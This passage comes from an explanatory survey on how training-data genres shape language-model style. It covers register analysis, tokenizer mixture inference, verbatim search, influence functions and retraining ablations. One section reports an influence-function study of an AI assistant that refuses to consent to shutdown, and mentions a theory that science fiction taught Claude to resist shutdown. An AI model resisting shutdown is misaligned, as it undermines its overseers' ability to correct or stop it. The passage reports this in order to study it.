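| *You* and *your* | 10 | 10 | 30 | 15 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Verbs of thought (*think*, *assume*) | 18 | 8 | 30 | 14 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Nouns | 180 | 40 | 140 | 240 | −1.0 | +1.5 |

Nouns belong to the informational end, so their z-score is subtracted. The real ending scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.5, and the model's ending scores 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.5. An average text scores 0, so the model has given a chatty letter an ending that is more informational than average.

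People's style also changes within a text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of British texts and compared the models' continuations with the originals. On the involved–informational dimension, the human continuations were 1.5 points more informational than the openings. The researchers therefore measured each model's shift relative to the variation between the two parts of the human texts. Most models still moved towards the informational end, and they used fewer words whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "here" and "now".

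An average over all genres can hide where a shift occurs. When Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version that only continues text, the two differed on the first two dimensions mainly in fiction and hardly differed in news and academic writing. Shifts were much larger in Czech than in English, as one would expect if the models had seen less Czech, though a little of the gap arises because the Czech totals combine eight dimensions and the English totals six.

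### Habits from pretraining or post-training

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, applied 66 of Biber's features to a larger collection. They started with 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with the next 500 words of the original. They discarded every text for which at least one model refused or gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290.

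GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives such as "development", 2.1 times as often. Given only the 66 features, a classifier correctly identified whether a text came from a human or from one of the six models 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused a larger and a smaller version of the same model.

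GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate and "camaraderie" at 162 times, and such words turned up in unexpected genres. Some of this vocabulary looks carried over from fiction, but Reinhart and colleagues conclude that post-training, and not just the choice of pretraining text, produces the noun-heavy style. Four of the six models were versions of Llama 3, which Meta releases both as a base model, with pretraining only, and as an instruction-tuned model, with post-training. The instruction-tuned versions shared some of GPT-4o's overused words and constructions, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates.

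That is a sound conclusion for Llama 3, but it doesn't rule out defaults from pretraining. A 500-word blog excerpt is strong evidence that the text to be continued is a blog, so the mixture formula predicts that the base model's default will hardly matter. A short, neutral prompt would test the default better. Post-training text also has its own register, and Li and colleagues' work on literal translations showed that models pick up style from fine-tuning examples. The noun-heavy style may therefore still be a genre effect that arises in post-training, but this is hard to check because developers rarely publish their fine-tuning examples.

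The comparison is also harder to interpret for newer models, because recent web text includes a lot of chatbot writing. A base model could learn an assistant's style from it without any post-training. Partly for this reason, Milička and colleagues included davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, which reproduced human style well.

*Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) tested how well models reproduce the syntax of particular domains. The researchers gave Llama and Mistral models the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, and the titles of questions from "Explain Like I'm 5", a forum for simple explanations. They measured reading difficulty and four properties of sentence structure. On nearly every measure, the models' sentences varied less than people's, and unusually complex sentences were rarer.

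On average, the models' news and Wikipedia articles were mostly more complex than the originals and their forum answers were easier to read, so the genres did not converge on a neutral middle. Ju and colleagues suggest that models produce an exaggerated version of each domain. The evidence for this is mixed, because the forum answers also contained a greater variety of grammatical relations and phrase types per sentence, which makes them more complex in that respect. Some additions clearly came from other genres. Wikipedia articles gained essay-like conclusions, and a news item about a software release ended like an advertisement. All the models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show at which stage of training they learned to do this.

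More recent studies still find an impersonal style in model-written text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns and 14% more nouns than essays people wrote themselves. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated individual reviewers, but each model's reviews still formed a distinct cluster. Such studies can identify a model by its style, but not the training text it learned that style from.

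### Estimating the training mixture from a tokenizer

Many companies keep their training text secret but publish the tokenizer so customers can estimate costs. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that a tokenizer can reveal the proportions of different kinds of text in its own training sample.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, which in English are single characters, and finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in the sample. It merges that pair into one token and repeats the process thousands of times. It might first join "t" and "h", then "th" and "e". The finished tokenizer contains the merges in order, and each one implies that no other pair was more frequent at that step:

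Σ over kinds of text i of share(i) × rate of the merged pair in i ≥ Σ over kinds of text i of share(i) × rate of any other pair in i

As an invented example, suppose a sample contains only prose and code. The pair "t" and "h" occurs 20 times per 1,000 pairs in prose and 4 times in code. A semicolon followed by a line break never occurs in prose but occurs 12 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, that pair was at least as common in the whole sample, so the share of code, c, must satisfy 12c ≥ 20(1 − c) + 4c. Code therefore made up at least 71% of the sample. Other merges set upper limits on c. Real samples are noisy, so Hayase and colleagues' program looks for the shares that violate thousands of such inequalities as little as possible.

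The method was tested on tokenizers trained for the purpose on known mixtures of text. For mixtures of five languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, they were off by about 1.3 points, compared with about 20 for random guessing. Kinds of English are harder to separate than languages because they share most of their vocabulary.

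Hayase and colleagues applied the method to commercial tokenizers and estimated that books made up 7% to 26% of the text each was trained on. They estimated 15% for GPT-2, although OpenAI had described its training text as web pages. They estimated 23% for the first Llama model, although Meta had reported only 4.5% books in the model's training text. They suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. Developers also reuse tokenizers, and Llama 3's begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's. A tokenizer is therefore only indirect evidence about the text a model was trained on.

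The investigator also has to supply examples of each kind of text that resemble the hidden sample. When the researchers used Wikipedia to represent languages that the tokenizer had learned from web pages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points. Merges never cross word boundaries, so the method can't detect phrases or sentence structure. It may distinguish books from code, but nobody has shown that it can separate genres as similar as sermons and debates.

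### Searching the training text for a match

When a model's full training text is available, an investigator can search it for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to find passages of an answer that occur word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. It keeps the longest and rarest ones and shows up to ten documents for each. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

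A match proves that the phrase was in the training text, but not that the model learned it from the matched document or would have written something else without it. The same phrase may also occur in a film script or a review, and the model may have put it together from more general patterns. The tool's developers warn users against treating matches as causes.

A failed search doesn't prove that a source is absent. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to find the source of longer pieces of code once someone had renamed the variables, because each new name broke the match. Many genre habits, such as frequent nominalisation, have no exact wording to search for, because they can appear in sentences that nobody has written before.

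A passage that a model completes word for word may not have been in its training text, even if the passage is long. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could reproduce from the first, deleted every exact copy from the training text, and trained a new model. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some had near-duplicates in the remaining text, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

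Because near-duplicates can have this effect, Whisper's German subtitle credit points to subtitles in its training data but not to one particular file.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

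influence of document z on f = −∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. L(z, θ) is the model's error in predicting document z, and ∇ gives the rate of change with respect to each parameter. Extra training on the document would move the parameters in the direction −∇L. H measures how quickly the error on the whole training text would change as the parameters move, so H⁻¹ shrinks movements that would sharply raise that error. Multiplying by ∇f shows how much the remaining movement would raise or lower f. A positive score means more weight on the document should make the answer more likely.

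For a model with 52 billion parameters, the matrix H would have 52 billion rows and columns, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation. In one of their test cases, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the assistant's answer, and one was about Anglican bishops. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science fiction novel in which the spaceship computer Hal asks why the crew has to leave, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

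This result bears on Anthropic's theory that science fiction taught Claude to resist shutdown. It shows that a science fiction story can rank highly for influence, but the desert passage suggests that the theme of survival mattered as well as the genre. A post-trained assistant wrote the answer, but the researchers calculated influence for models that had only been pretrained. They also searched only part of the training text, and influence was spread over many documents.

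The passages that most influence a model's answer are often not the ones that state the relevant information. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text for the sources of its factual answers. Their influence method was worse than an ordinary word search at finding passages that stated the fact, but better at finding passages that made the answer more probable after one more training step on them. Some of these passages only reinforced general expectations about names or types of fact, which is how one would expect a prior to form.

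To study genre, an investigator can group the results by kind of text:

lift = genre's share of the highest-scoring documents ÷ genre's share of the training text

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) groups influential documents by source dataset. Estimates of influence may be more reliable for groups than for single documents. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text and on arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, bare facts, verbal instructions and code. They scored blocks of training text with a method that follows the training steps, then checked the predictions by removing some blocks and retraining.

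Over 100 training steps, the predicted and actual effects agreed closely in the larger model, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Over a full training run, tested in the smaller model, the correlation was only about 0.2. Rankings of individual blocks also did not carry over to runs with different random starting points or settings, with correlations of at most 0.09, but the patterns by format did. Worked examples and bare facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common as expected by chance among the most helpful blocks, and also among the most harmful ones. The two effects largely cancelled out, which would not have been visible from the most helpful blocks alone.

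High scores can also be ambiguous, because a text's structure, source and wording can all produce the same score (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*). The paper describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which deleting the 10% of documents most strongly linked to toxic output reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Shared function words and odd tokens in harmless text had inflated the scores. After correcting for these and penalising specific tokens during training, Coalson and colleagues cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

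*dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for tracing training data, runs these calculations on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries. This leaves more computing time for checking the scores by retraining, though it doesn't make the scores themselves more accurate.

### Retraining with one thing changed

The strongest evidence comes from a matched ablation, which compares two models trained identically except for the genre of their training text. Researchers can then observe the effect of genre instead of estimating it. If the models differ after the same post-training by more than repeated runs of the same experiment do, the change in the text caused the difference, even if nobody knows how.

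It is difficult to change only the genre, because several other properties tend to change with it:

- Topic: both collections should cover the same subjects.
- Quality: both should contain similar numbers of errors from careless writing or scanning.
- Amount: both models should see the same number of tokens, with the same amount of repetition and the same shares of all other text.
- Date: both should come from the same period.

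Lee and colleagues removed 12.5% of the training blocks, taking them from one kind of text at a time, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Removing web text seemed to help, as the model solved 15 more arithmetic problems out of 200. But removing it also raised arithmetic's share of the remaining blocks from 50% to 57.1% (50 ÷ 87.5). The model may have improved because it saw proportionally more arithmetic, rather than because web text was harmful.

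Removing worked examples had a much larger effect. The model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after random removal. But the test questions used the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have lost familiarity with the format, the ability to do the arithmetic, or both. A test in a second format would help separate these possibilities.

Researchers can keep topics the same across genres by having a language model rewrite the same documents in another genre, but the rewriting model may add its own style to the text, which can affect the results. They also need several runs for each condition, which many of the ablations in earlier sections lacked.

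Removing a genre may make no difference to a model's habit even if the genre contributed to it, because the model can learn the same habit from the remaining text. For example, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted sequences from the training text, but the new model still learned many of them from similar passages. Adding more of the genre, as well as removing it, can help reveal such an effect.

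The main obstacle is still the compute needed for pretraining experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces it by running many experiments within one training run, including a repeat of the deletion experiment. This method suits small insertions and deletions better than large changes in genre, which would affect all the other experiments in the run.

The table compares these methods with others from earlier sections.

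| Method | Access needed | What it can show | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional analysis | Outputs and comparable human text | How a model's style differs from that of a genre | A post-training habit looks like one from pretraining |
| Register or translationese classifier | Outputs and labelled examples | Which kind of text an output resembles | The classifier has learned topics or names |
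| Frequency ratios | Outputs, training text and a reference corpus | Which words may come from the training text | Common words such as *you* count as signs of a genre |
| Test rewritten in another style | Outputs or probabilities | Whether style affects performance | The rewriting also changes difficulty or content |
| N-gram overlap | Training text and test results | Whether a model does worse on unfamiliar wording | Shared topics look like shared style |
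| Tokenizer inference | Tokenizer and samples of each kind of text | Approximate shares of broad kinds of text | The tokenizer and the model learned from different mixtures |
| Word-for-word search | Outputs and full training text | Where a phrase occurs | A common phrase looks like the source of an answer |
| Influence functions | Weights and training text | Which documents probably made an answer more likely | Shared words produce a high score that retraining doesn't confirm |
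| Matched ablation | Training text and the means to retrain | Whether a change of genre changes behaviour | Topic, quality, amount or date changed too, or the runs differed by chance |
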